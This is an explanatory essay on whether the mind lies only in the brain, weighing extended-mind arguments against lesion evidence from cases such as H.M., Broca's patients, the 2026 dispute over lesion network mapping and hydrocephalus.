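# Is the mind only in the brain? Evidence from brain damage and the extended-mind debate

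## The question and the main positions

Philosophers, psychologists and neurologists disagree about where the mind is, meaning which physical things make up abilities such as remembering, perceiving and calculating. The standard assumption in cognitive science was that all of these things are in the brain. Since the 1980s a growing number of researchers have argued that they include the rest of the body, and some would add notebooks, instruments and other people. Neurologists' descriptions of people who lose an ability after brain damage bear on the dispute, as do philosophers' arguments about what it would take for something outside the brain to be part of thinking.

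On 1 September 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known in the literature as H.M. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each lobe. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, but he still reasoned well. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, give his IQ as 112 and his score on a memory scale as 67, where about 100 is average. Ten months after his family moved house he had not learned the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly.

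*Embarking on a memory assessment* provides the other case, from interviews with older people who have memory problems. One participant opened a diary and said "this is my life". If the diary has no entry about collecting the grandchildren, the participant does not collect them. Another participant called a son "my external memory".

H.M. lost brain tissue and, with it, the ability to turn new events into lasting memories, so it seems natural to conclude that the ability was in his brain. If someone who relies on a diary to remember errands leaves it on a train, their remembering also suffers, this time from the loss of an object outside the brain. By the same reasoning, part of their memory was in the diary. A neurologist might object that a change in the brain had already impaired their memory and that the diary only compensated for it. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and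 Chalmers (1998) defended the more surprising view that such an object can be part of a person's memory. Their example was Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in a notebook.

Both situations can occur in one person. JC was a 20-year-old university student when an aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery, burst. Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari (2012), in *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, report that a scan found damage only in the area of the hippocampus. JC's recall is normal when tested immediately but zero after a delay. Over the ten years after the aneurysm burst, he built an elaborate system of external memory aids. Wilson, J.C. and Hughes (1997), in *Coping with amnesia*, put together its history from notes kept by JC, his aunt and his psychologist. There is no evidence that H.M. ever used such reminders. According to *Compensating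 for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, he may have found diary entries hard to write and hard to understand later. If we count only what is inside the head, the two men lost much the same ability. Whether JC regained some of his memory or learned to manage without it depends on whether external aids can be part of memory.

### Causes and constituents

A thing can matter to a process by causing it or by being one of its parts. The entry on "4E" cognition (embodied, embedded, enacted, extended) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a car. The motor is a constituent, because having one is part of what it is to be a car. Fuel makes the car go, but a car with an empty tank is still a car. Constitution is the relation of a part to whatever it helps make up.

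Remembering is a process, so its parts can't be identified just by looking inside an object. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) offers a closer comparison with a pair of scissors cutting a rope. An explanation of the cutting lists the components (two blades with handles, and the screw that joins them) and what they do (the sharpened edges slide against each other as the handles close). The items on that list are the constituents, and which items belong on it depends on what is being explained. The hand that closes the scissors is an outside cause if the topic is how scissors cut, but it is one of the parts if the topic is how a tailor cuts cloth. Some disagreements about the location of memory may arise because one side is explaining how a brain stores a trace and the other is explaining how a person gets to the right address.

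When losing something ruins an ability, the failure does not by itself show whether the lost thing was part of the ability or only something the ability needed. A car won't run without a motor or without fuel, but only the motor is part of the car. Defenders of the view that the mind extends beyond the skull accept this. Wheeler, who argues for that view in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, grants that a thought may depend causally on outside things in intricate ways without those things being part of it.

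### Six views

On the **brain-bound view**, all the physical processes that make up human thought take place in the brain or nervous system. If this is right, anything else that thinking draws on, such as the hands or a diary, supports thought without being part of it. The claim covers every case of human thought, so one exception would refute it.

Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle, adapted from Clark, to illustrate several of the positions. We can imagine a player who looks at the pieces, solves the entire puzzle in her head and then uses her hands only to put the pieces in place. Real players pick pieces up, turn them round and try them in the gap, and they seem to work out much of the solution as they do so.

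**Embodied cognition** is the family of views on which the body outside the brain, or the brain's systems for sensing and moving, shape or partly make up thought. The weak form requires only that those brain systems take part in higher thought, for example that understanding the word "kick" partly consists in activity in the brain's foot area. This is compatible with the brain-bound view, since the foot area is in the brain. The strong form requires that some thinking has parts such as posture, movement or the workings of the gut, so that turning a jigsaw piece by hand would be part of figuring out where it goes. Some of the evidence its supporters cite doesn't establish the strong form. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the position of the eyes. The visual fields of a human's two eyes overlap across roughly 135 degrees and those of a horse across only 65 to 80, and horses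 judge depth several times better with both eyes than with one. An animal's build clearly affects what it can perceive, but it might do so only by determining which signals reach the brain, which would make it a cause of perception rather than part of it.

**Embedded cognition** is the view that thinking depends heavily on the environment but that no part of it takes place there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* gives the example of children who are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can move pieces of a pie than when they can only look at them. The embedded view is right only if such objects help substantially without being part of the thinking, so that the pieces make the calculation easier but the child still does all of it.

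**Extended cognition** is the view that some cognitive processes have parts outside the body. On this view, the pieces of pie would be part of the child's calculating while the child moves them. One case in which an outside object is part of a cognitive process would be enough to make the view true. The **extended mind** is the stronger claim that some mental states, such as beliefs, are partly located outside the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings of the extended view. Some take it to mean that cognition goes on in the outside object, and others only that the object is part of a larger cognitive system, even if no thinking happens within it, much as the screw is part of a pair of scissors but doesn't cut. The objection that a notebook cannot think does not count against the second reading, which does not claim that it can.

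Studies in which people do better with pie pieces, calculators or diaries don't settle whether cognition is embedded or extended, because both views predict the improvement. This is why the philosophical debate is mostly about whether such tools are part of cognition, rather than whether they help.

**Enactive** views hold that cognition emerges from, or consists in, an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. When someone walks round a table, its appearance changes in regular ways as they move. The enactive view requires that a practical grasp of these regularities be part of seeing the table, as well as any help it gives in learning to see. Enactivists point to a device that turns the picture from a head-mounted camera into touches on the skin or tongue. After some hours of practice, a person who had lost their sight could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around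 it, provided that they controlled the camera's movements themselves. This is good evidence that self-produced movement matters to perception, but it does not settle whether the movement is part of perceiving or a condition for it. Radical enactivists also want to explain cognition without any mental representations.

**Distributed cognition** is the study of thinking as something a whole system of people and instruments does. Its pioneer, Edwin Hutchins, examined navigation on large naval vessels, a job too big for one person. The crew passes information through spoken reports, gestures and lines on a chart. The system may have several centres or none, whereas an extended mind always belongs to an individual. Hutchins regards distributed cognition as a perspective on all thinking, not a special kind of thinking, so the approach succeeds if it explains things that studying each sailor separately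 would miss. The claim that a crew has thoughts of its own would need a separate argument.

Miłkowski and colleagues doubt that it is worth trying to choose among the embodied, embedded, extended, enactive and distributed approaches. They think these are rules of thumb about what sorts of factors to look for, and are too abstract to yield predictions on their own. The embodied approach, for instance, does not predict how a faculty meeting will decide. This seems a fair account of how many laboratories work, but it does not settle the question about JC. A complete model of how he keeps his appointments would have to include his memory aids, and one could still ask whether keeping appointments in that way is remembering.

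### What might lie outside the brain

"The mind" covers several things, which need not share a location. A cognitive process, such as doing long multiplication, happens over time. A mental state is a condition a person is in, such as believing that a museum is on 53rd Street. Many beliefs are dispositional, meaning that a person holds them even when asleep or thinking of something else. Conscious experience is what it is like for someone to see red or to be in pain.

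Clark and Chalmers treat cognitive processes, beliefs and experiences differently. They first argue that some cognitive processes extend into the world, but admit that this is compatible with the brain fixing every belief, desire and experience. They then argue separately that beliefs can extend too, and allow that experiences may be determined internally. Some people reject extended cognition because they identify the cognitive with the conscious, and find it absurd that consciousness could extend into a notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that much uncontroversial cognition, including memory retrieval and language processing, happens outside consciousness. The reply is sound on this point, but it also limits their own case, because someone could accept that long multiplication on paper is extended cognition and still hold that beliefs and experiences are in the head.

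An older doctrine, externalism about meaning, sounds similar. Hilary Putnam (1975) and Tyler Burge (1979) argued that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings and history. For example, on an imagined Twin Earth where a different substance fills the lakes, an Earth dweller's exact duplicate has thoughts about that substance, not about water. This doctrine concerns what gives a thought its content and leaves open where the thinking takes place. Similarly, a photograph is of a particular person because that person stood before the camera, wherever the photograph is kept. Clark and Chalmers set the doctrine aside because the outside facts in its examples lie in the past and make no difference to what the twins do now, whereas a change to Otto's notebook would send him to a different street.

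### Functionalism and the question of place

Much of the case for extension rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A wake-up alarm, for example, has to let someone choose a time and then wake them at that time. A wind-up clock, a phone, and a hotel receptionist with a list of room numbers can all do this. The definition doesn't specify a material or a location, so the receptionist can do the job from the ground floor.

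A functionalist describes belief in the same way. Someone who wants to visit the museum and believes it is on 53rd Street will walk to 53rd Street, and the belief is whatever state plays that part in guiding action. Nothing in this description requires the state to be inside the skull, which is why Clark and Chalmers remark that "there is nothing sacred about skull and skin". Wheeler relies on a narrower form of functionalism that concerns only the machinery behind thought. On this version, a component's contribution is cognitive because of the job it does in producing the person's thinking and behaviour, whatever the component is made of.

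Functionalism leaves open where the mind is located. A functionalist can consistently believe that only brains in fact do the relevant jobs. Whether anything else does them depends largely on how finely the jobs are described. A diary may count as remembering an address if that only means having the address available when it is needed, but almost certainly doesn't if remembering includes the particular ways human memories fade and interfere with one another.

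Embodied and extended views of the mind can also conflict, although people often present the second as a further step in the same direction. Wheeler takes up Clark's distinction between two ways of stressing the body. Some theorists think that flesh makes a special contribution that nothing else could make, while others think the body is one element among several and matters because of what it does. Only the second view leads naturally to the claim that a notebook can be part of the mind. If nothing can replace the living body, then a notebook cannot, and strong embodiment becomes a reason to resist the extended mind.

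### Common ground about the brain

None of the six positions implies that people could think without brains. Wheeler states explicitly that even in the most head-centred picture of the jigsaw player, the issue is not whether the mind is an immaterial substance. Otto needs a brain to read his notebook and act on what he reads, and the ship's navigators need theirs to plot a line on the chart.

The fact that thought requires a brain therefore doesn't decide between these views. The brain-bound view needs the stronger premise that nothing outside the nervous system is ever part of the mind. This doesn't follow from the brain being necessary, just as a car needing a motor doesn't mean that the motor is the whole car. H.M.'s operation left him unable to learn a new address, but a believer in extended minds would have predicted this too, since that view also allows the hippocampus to be part of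 human memory. Telling the views apart requires cases in which something other than the brain changes, such as when the body stops sending its signals or someone loses a diary.

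## What brain damage shows about where an ability is located

For more than 160 years, neurologists have worked out where abilities are located by studying people with lesions, which are regions of damaged tissue. When someone loses an ability after damage to one part of the brain, the neurologist infers that the ability depends on that part, a claim called a localisation. A scan of a healthy person can show that a region is active during reading, but not whether it contributes to reading. If people can no longer read after losing the region, it probably did contribute.

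### From a lesion to a location

The simplest evidence is that people with damage in a certain place tend to have a certain difficulty. This association is weak evidence on its own. A patient who does badly at recognising faces after a stroke may be exhausted, or may not have understood the instructions. If a patient loses two abilities together, such as writing and calculating, one region may serve both, or the stroke may have damaged two neighbouring regions.

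Neurologists therefore also test what the patient can still do. In a **single dissociation**, a patient has lost ability A but kept ability B. Exhaustion or misunderstanding is then a less likely explanation for the loss, since either would probably have affected both abilities. But a single dissociation is not enough to conclude that A has its own brain system, as these invented scores illustrate.

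| | Naming objects (out of 20) | Recognising faces (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 19 | 18 |
| Anna | 18 | 7 |
| Bruno | 8 | 17 |

Suppose we have tested only Anna, who names objects almost normally but is very bad at recognising faces. Faces look much more alike than a kettle and a shoe do, so they may simply be harder to recognise. Imagine that both tasks draw on a single capacity for analysing shapes, and that naming objects takes 40% of a healthy person's capacity while recognising faces takes 80%. If Anna's injury has left her with 60%, she will pass the object test and fail the face test, even if the brain has no system just for faces.

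Bruno has the opposite pattern. To fail at naming objects, he would need to have less than 40% of the capacity left, but then he should fail at faces too. The exact percentages don't matter. Suppose each score depends only on how much of the shared capacity a person has, and having more never lowers a score. Then Anna must have more of it than Bruno, because she scores better on objects, and Bruno must have more than Anna, because he scores better on faces. These can't both be true, so the two tasks must depend on at least two things that damage can affect separately. This pattern, in which one patient has lost A and kept B while another has lost B and kept A, is called a **double dissociation**.

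H.M. is one half of a famous double dissociation. Despite his memory loss, he could repeat a string of digits about as well as anyone if he did so immediately. Shallice and Warrington (1970), in *Independent functioning of verbal memory stores*, described a man known as K.F. who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words at a normal rate. Holding words in mind for a few seconds is therefore separable from learning them for good. K.F.'s case was also hard to reconcile with the theory that everything must pass through the short-term store that holds digits before it can enter lasting memory.

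A double dissociation does not always mean that one brain system handles A and another handles B. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a simulated neural network that reads words. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, while severe damage to another set mostly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Yet both sets took part in reading both kinds of word, so "abstract words" and "concrete words" were poor names for the different jobs they did. A double dissociation therefore usually shows that there are two separable things, but we need more evidence to say what they are.

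### What has to be true for the inference to work

The test has to measure the ability in question. A patient who cannot speak will fail a naming test even if she recognises every object.

Generalising from one patient's lesion to other people also assumes that their brains are organised in roughly the same way. This assumption holds fairly well for language. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in the great majority of right-handed people, but the right hemisphere is dominant in a substantial minority of left-handers. A neurologist who generalised from one of those left-handers would be wrong about which hemisphere is dominant in most people.

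Another assumption is that the rest of the patient's brain works as it did before the damage, but patients often find new ways of doing things. SM, a man who has had trouble recognising objects and faces since a car accident at 18, can work out what a complicated shape is given enough time to "solve the puzzle", as he puts it. An examiner who gave him unlimited time and recorded only his correct answers might conclude that the injury had spared his ability to see whole shapes.

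Finally, the damage has to be where the neurologist thinks it is, and the rest of the brain has to be working as it did before. The field's two most famous patients show how hard the first condition is to meet.

### Broca's patient and H.M.

In April 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, a 51-year-old who had lived in the Bicêtre hospital near Paris for 21 years. Leborgne answered almost every question with the syllable "tan", usually said twice, though he could swear when angry. He seemed to understand most of what people said to him. When Broca asked how long he had been at the hospital, Leborgne opened one hand four times and then held up one finger to indicate 21. His right arm and later his right leg had become paralyzed, but he could still move his tongue and lips.

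Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found a cavity about the size of a hen's egg in the left side of his brain. The damage covered a large area, but Broca reasoned that it had spread slowly and had probably begun where it was worst, in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. Because Leborgne had lost his speech first, Broca proposed that this area was needed for articulate speech. Later that year he found a smaller lesion in much the same place in Lelong, an 84-year-old who had only a few words left. Neurologists still call the region Broca's area.

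Broca kept both brains whole, so he could see only their surfaces. Dronkers and colleagues scanned them with MRI in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). Leborgne's lesion went deep, destroying the insula, a fold of cortex hidden under the frontal and temporal lobes. Both men also had damage to a long bundle of fibres that connects the front and back of the hemisphere. Mohr and colleagues had already reported in *Broca aphasia* (1978) that damage confined to Broca's area typically causes a brief loss of speech, not the lasting loss Leborgne had. Broca was right that speech depends heavily on the left frontal region, but Leborgne's symptoms probably came from the loss of several structures and the connections between them.

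H.M.'s lesion was surgical, so its position was more certain. His other abilities were also unusually well preserved. Milner trained him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward for everyone at first. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. This suggested that learning a skill and remembering events rely on different brain structures. Scoville and Milner also described a patient whose operation had removed the tissue just in front of the hippocampus, including the amygdala, but spared the hippocampus itself. That patient had no comparable memory loss, which suggested that the hippocampus was the important structure.

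Scoville estimated that he had removed about eight centimetres of tissue on each side. When Corkin and colleagues scanned H.M. in the 1990s, they found that it was closer to five, and that the back part of the hippocampus remained on both sides. This remnant was probably of little use to him, because the operation had also removed nearly all of the entorhinal cortex, through which most information reaches the hippocampus. After his death in 2008, Annese and colleagues cut his brain into 2,401 slices. They confirmed that a good deal of the hippocampus had survived, and found a previously unknown small lesion in the left frontal lobe. H.M.'s case therefore shows that the inner temporal lobe is necessary for lasting memories of events, but it is poor evidence about which structure inside it matters. JC's damage was more confined, so his case is better evidence that the hippocampus itself matters.

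### Comparing many patients at once

Single patients may be unusual, so researchers also study groups. In voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, a computer aligns scans of the patients' brains and divides them into voxels, cubes a few millimetres or less across. At each voxel, it compares the test scores of patients who have damage there with the scores of those who don't. For example, among 60 patients who took a comprehension test, the 22 with damage at one voxel might average 9 out of 20, while the other 38 average 15. A statistical test estimates how likely such a gap would be if damage there made no difference, and the computer marks the voxels where the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Bates and colleagues introduced the method in 2003 with 101 stroke patients. They found that damage to the insula and the fibres deep in the parietal lobe was associated with halting speech,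 while damage to the middle of the temporal lobe was associated with poor comprehension.

A brain may contain 100,000 or more voxels. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 5,000 will be marked by mistake, so researchers need a stricter threshold. The right threshold depends on their goal. According to *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026), lenient settings are more likely to find the relevant region but also mark many irrelevant voxels. Researchers who use them should be cautious about claiming that damage to the marked tissue causes the deficit.

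A stricter threshold does not correct for the effect of blood supply on where damage occurs. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery, which puts everything that artery feeds at risk. Voxels supplied by the same branch therefore tend to be damaged together, and an analysis can link a symptom to one voxel when damage to its neighbour caused it. This seems to have happened with the insula. Dronkers (1996), in *A new brain region for coordinating speech articulation*, compared 25 stroke patients who had trouble planning the movements of speech with 19 who did not. All 25 had damage to one part of the left insula, and none of the 19 did. But the insula is fed by the artery most often blocked in strokes, so large strokes of many kinds damage it. Hillis and colleagues (2004), in *Re-examining the brain regions crucial for orchestrating speech articulation*, instead chose 40 patients with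 damage to the insula and 40 without it, and examined them soon after their strokes. Speech-planning trouble was no more common in the first group, but it was associated with damage or low blood flow in Broca's area. Recruiting more patients would not have solved the problem, because arteries follow a similar course in everyone.

Damage can also impair other regions by cutting off their usual input, even if those regions look healthy on a scan. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis. SM's lesion is 990 cubic millimetres, smaller than a sugar cube, and lies entirely in the right hemisphere, yet his difficulty is so severe that his doctors might have expected damage on both sides. He named 61% of intact pictures of objects correctly, compared with 97% for healthy people. When the experimenters cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, he named only 9%, compared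 with about 80% for healthy people.

Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, recorded SM's brain activity through electrodes on his scalp while he looked at such pictures. In healthy people, this activity varies with how scrambled an object is. In SM it varied less, both around the lesion and in the corresponding part of the undamaged left hemisphere. On the left, the difference appeared only in one slow rhythm, but earlier brain scans had also found a weak response in that area. With one patient and five controls, we can't tell whether this weak response contributes to his difficulty recognizing objects. If it does, a map that marked only his lesion would leave out part of what his object recognition needs.

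Brains reorganise after injury, sometimes extensively, so a patient tested ten years after a stroke may succeed by using tissue that played little part in the ability before. Testing within days avoids this, but swelling and the injury's effects on distant parts of the brain are at their worst then. A good study reports when it tested people, and ideally tests them more than once.

### Lesion network mapping

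Some symptoms don't seem to depend on damage to any one place. Lesions that cause hallucinations are scattered across the brain, and even memory loss can follow damage outside the hippocampus. One possible explanation is that the lesions are in different parts of the same network, and damage to any of those parts can cause the same symptom.

Researchers developed lesion network mapping in 2015 to find such networks. *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* (Joutsa, Corp and Fox, 2022) explains the method. The researcher marks a patient's lesion on a standard brain and turns to a connectome, here a large set of scans of healthy people resting in a scanner. Two regions count as functionally connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together in these people. The researcher finds every region connected in this way to the lesion site, repeats the process for each patient with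 the same symptom, and looks for regions that recur across patients. The scans have to come from other people because the patient's tissue at the lesion site is dead and has no activity to compare with that of other regions.

When researchers applied the method to 89 lesions that had caused hallucinations, they found that all the sites were connected to a groove in the temporal lobe and to parts of the cerebellum. Those that caused visual hallucinations were also connected to the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Results like this made the method popular, and researchers began using it to choose targets for brain stimulation. By 2026 there were more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials under way.

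### The dispute of 2026

Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, was trying the method on schizophrenia in December 2024 when he noticed that a published map for psychosis looked very much like those for addiction and depression. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, he kept finding the same regions in other papers, including for conditions he saw no reason to connect, such as psychosis and migraine.

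Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the resemblance to the arithmetic. Divide the brain into 1,000 regions and put the healthy volunteers' data into a table, *C*, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The entry *C*(*i*, *r*) is the strength of the connection between regions *i* and *r*. A patient with a lesion in region *i* contributes row *i* of the table. For *S* patients with lesions in regions *i*₁ to *i*ₛ, the value of the finished map at region *r* is just an average:

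map(*r*) = [*C*(*i*₁, *r*) + *C*(*i*₂, *r*) + … + *C*(*i*ₛ, *r*)] / *S*

The patients' lesions determine which rows go into the average, but every number in the rows comes from healthy people. A hub region's activity might correlate at about 0.5 with most of the brain, while a quiet region's correlates with almost nothing. If three patients with migraine have lesions at sites A, B and C, and three with psychosis have them at D, E and F, the two groups share no site, but the hub will still stand out in both averages and the quiet region won't. If there were 1,000 patients, one for each region, the average would include every row and show only how well connected each region is in healthy people. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that maps made from 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, already correlated with this pattern at above 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect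 match.

They then took a published map based on patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own movements, and replaced the real lesions with randomly placed ones 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a typical correlation of 0.84 with the original. Of the 102 published maps they re-analysed, 78 showed a significant trace of the general connection pattern. Adjusting the maps for how severe each patient's symptoms were did not remove the problem, because the adjusted maps draw on the same table.

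These findings are damaging, but some descriptions of them go too far, such as The Transmitter's report that the method gives a nearly identical map for any condition. Across the 102 maps, the average correlation between pairs was 0.40, which means that most of the variation in a typical pair is not shared. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also point out that nine basic features of the healthy connectome account for 93% of the variation within the maps they could test this way. That does not by itself make the maps alike, because each can combine the nine features in different proportions, just as the same three numbers, set to different values, can describe a red pixel or a green one.

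Their better evidence comes from directly testing the 78 maps for which they had the original lesion data. Seventy of these maps did not differ from what random lesions would produce, even by a lenient standard.

Defenders of the method replied that they had known about the hubs for years and already corrected for them. Aaron Boes, one of its developers, said that his group compares patients with well-matched controls and checks whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox at Harvard reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps were specific to each condition. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Siddiqi mainly objected that the critics had left out specificity testing, which compares lesions that cause the symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. If a hub is prominent in both groups, it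 should cancel out. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), for instance, uses 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes as its comparison group. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026) uses 97 lesions from patients without the symptoms studied, as well as a set of randomly placed lesions.

This reply is reasonable, since a control group is meant to cancel out whatever is common to everyone. But van den Heuvel and colleagues had considered such tests and argued that they are too easy to pass. They generated artificial sets of lesions that were random except for a little clustering. When the lesions overlapped only slightly, 64% of the sets passed the usual combination of tests, and when they overlapped somewhat more, 97% did. Clustered lesions do share connections, so these passes are not simply errors. But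 a researcher can pass the tests with any collection of lesions that is not scattered evenly, whether or not the network is related to the symptom.

Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear recipe for the analysis and that readers could easily miss how important the specificity tests were. František Váša of King's College London, who has not used the method, thought the truth lay somewhere between the two sides. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can rescue a procedure that takes all its networks from a single connectome, and his co-author Luca Cocchi thinks the method probably can't be saved.

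Several groups have since proposed better null models, which are estimates of what a map would look like if the symptom had no network behind it. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) move each real lesion to a random place in the brain, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. They do this 10,000 times and make a map each time. A region counts only if its connections with the real lesions are stronger than chance predicts for that region, so a hub needs stronger connections to count than a less connected region does. This also deals with the clustering problem, at least partly, because the random sets are as clustered as the real one.

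No region of the migraine map survived this test. No region survived for 100 artificial lesions or for a mixture of 100 lesions from ten conditions either, which is what should happen if the test works. Three other maps did survive. Lesions that impair vision were linked to the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it signals, lesions that cause stuttering were linked to the putamen, deep in the brain, and lesions that cause amnesia were linked to the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex.

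Cui and colleagues take this as proof that the method can find real networks. The results are encouraging, but neurologists already knew this sort of thing about vision and amnesia from H.M. and from ordinary lesion mapping. Lesion network mapping was supposed to help where lesions are scattered and nobody knows where to look, and it is less clear how many maps of that kind will hold up. The two sides' figures are compatible because 70 of 78 maps may be indistinguishable from chance while a few are real. For now, it seems wise to distrust any published network that has not passed a test against randomly moved lesions.

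Even a network that passes might not cause the symptom. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the connections are correlations. A doctor can't tell from them which part of the circuit produces the symptom, or whether to stimulate or suppress it. Hirabayashi proposes testing candidate circuits in animals, where researchers can switch particular cells and pathways on and off.

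### What varying only the brain can show

The older evidence still stands. Van den Heuvel and colleagues themselves suggest returning to the logic of ordinary lesion-symptom mapping and building on it. We can be confident that an ability needs a particular part of the brain when patients with well-defined lesions there lose the ability, patients with equally large lesions elsewhere keep it, and the pattern recurs in new patients. Double dissociations also show which abilities can be lost independently of each other. These are substantial discoveries, given that as late as 1950 the psychologist Karl Lashley, after decades of removing pieces of rats' brains, reported that he had found no particular place where memories were kept.

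A lesion study compares people whose brains differ and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For example, two people might be tested on long multiplication, both with pencil and paper. If the one with damage to the left parietal lobe fails and the healthy one succeeds, that is evidence that multiplication needs the parietal lobe. The comparison can't show whether multiplication also needs the paper, because both people had some. Without it, the healthy person might fail too. Nor can the comparison show whether the task needs a working hand, or anything else that every participant has.

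Memory tests deliberately remove outside help. An examiner who reads a patient a story and asks for it back half an hour later does not allow notes, because the test is meant to measure unaided memory. This is sensible in a clinic, but it means that JC's score of zero after a delay describes only his memory without his aids. To find out how much his remembering depends on those aids, researchers would have to test him with and without them while his brain stayed the same. Even that would not settle whether the aids are part of his memory.

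## Abilities that survive extensive brain damage

Some people think well despite extensive brain damage shown by a scan or an autopsy. *Long-term memory* (Forsdyke, 2014) uses such cases to question whether the brain stores memories at all. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017), a review funded by the Society for Psychical Research, mentions a theory that the brain is more like a receiver of memories than a store.

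If someone keeps an ability after losing a large part of the brain, the ability doesn't depend on the lost part, or no longer does, but it may depend on the part that remains. These cases are evidence for a mind outside the brain only if the remaining tissue is too little to support the ability, and nobody knows how much tissue is needed.

### Lashley's rats

Lashley failed to find a specific place where memory is stored, but he still explained memory as a function of the brain. In the 1920s he trained rats to run mazes and destroyed varying amounts of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. The more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made, especially in difficult mazes, while the position of the damage seemed to matter little. He called this mass action. He also proposed that any part of some areas could do the work of the whole area, which he called equipotentiality. He did not think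 this applied to every ability, since rats without their visual cortex could no longer tell patterns apart.

The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If each of these depends on its own brain region, a rat with a small lesion would lose one sense and rely on the others, while a rat with a large lesion would lose several. Errors would then increase with the size of the lesion even though each region had a separate function. Lashley answered that removing the visual cortex disrupted maze running more than blinding a rat did. This suggests that the visual cortex has functions besides vision, but not that it is interchangeable with other regions.

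Later experiments contradicted his main claim. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues made rats swim through cloudy water to a platform hidden under the surface. Rats without a hippocampus were bad at learning where the platform was, but rats that had lost only some of the cortex above the hippocampus learned almost normally.

Mass action holds roughly for tests that draw on many abilities at once. Grafman and colleagues (1986) studied Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds. The amount of brain tissue lost predicted a veteran's general intelligence score better than the wound's location did, but location mattered more for narrower abilities. Intelligence before the injury was the best predictor.

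### Hydrocephalus

In hydrocephalus, fluid collects in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and can squeeze the surrounding tissue against the skull. The British paediatrician John Lorber became famous for a patient who, he said, had "virtually no brain". Lewin (1980), in *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, reports that this young man had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber saw a layer of tissue "a millimeter or so" thick between the ventricles and the brain's surface, instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. He couldn't say whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150, compared with about 1,300 for an average adult brain.

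Lorber's later figures were much less dramatic. In 1984, he and a colleague estimated that the student's brain had 56% of the normal volume, which would be roughly 700 grams. In a ball 16 centimetres across, the outermost centimetre holds a third of the volume, but the outermost millimetre holds only about 4%. So if the later estimate is roughly right, most of the student's brain tissue can't have been in a layer as thin as Lorber first described. The estimate also included structures other than the two hemispheres, and the hemispheres had probably lost a larger share of their volume than the brain as a whole.

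The student was also not entirely healthy. Lewin wrote that his doctor referred him out of interest in his slightly large head, but according to Nahm and colleagues he had sought medical advice at 20 about a hormonal problem, and he began to have occasional seizures at 23. He was clearly intelligent, however, with an IQ of 130 at 25.

Lorber scanned 687 patients, and in 16 of them fluid seemed to fill more than 90% of the skull. Half of the 16 had an IQ of 100 or more. The anthropologist John Hawks, whose criticisms appear in the online essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, points out that half of all people have an IQ of at least 100. Either extreme hydrocephalus has no effect on intelligence on average or, much more likely, Lorber's patients were unusual. Of the patients described in *Adult outcome of pediatric hydrocephalus*, 31.8% needed special education and 5.7% had no schooling.

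Forsdyke treated a French case as confirmation of Lorber's. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a civil servant with enormously enlarged ventricles who was married and had two children. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95% of people's, and he scored 84 on the verbal tests and 70 on the others. His case is good evidence that someone with a severely distorted brain can have a job and a family, but not that the distortion leaves intelligence unaffected. Forsdyke also relied on a 2012 paper that the journal later retracted, apparently because it described the same man.

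In many such brains, much of the tissue seems to be squashed rather than missing. Lorber followed 54 babies whose layer of brain tissue was a centimetre thick or less. After surgeons put in a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid, the brains of 21 of them came to look normal. One boy's layer was 3 millimetres thick at seven weeks, and at ten he had an IQ of 135. Some of this recovery must have been ordinary growth, but babies produce few new cortical neurons after birth, so most of the neurons were probably there all along. Another study of children with hydrocephalus found no relation between how thin the cortex was before a shunt and later intelligence, which would be surprising if a thin layer meant that most of the neurons were gone.

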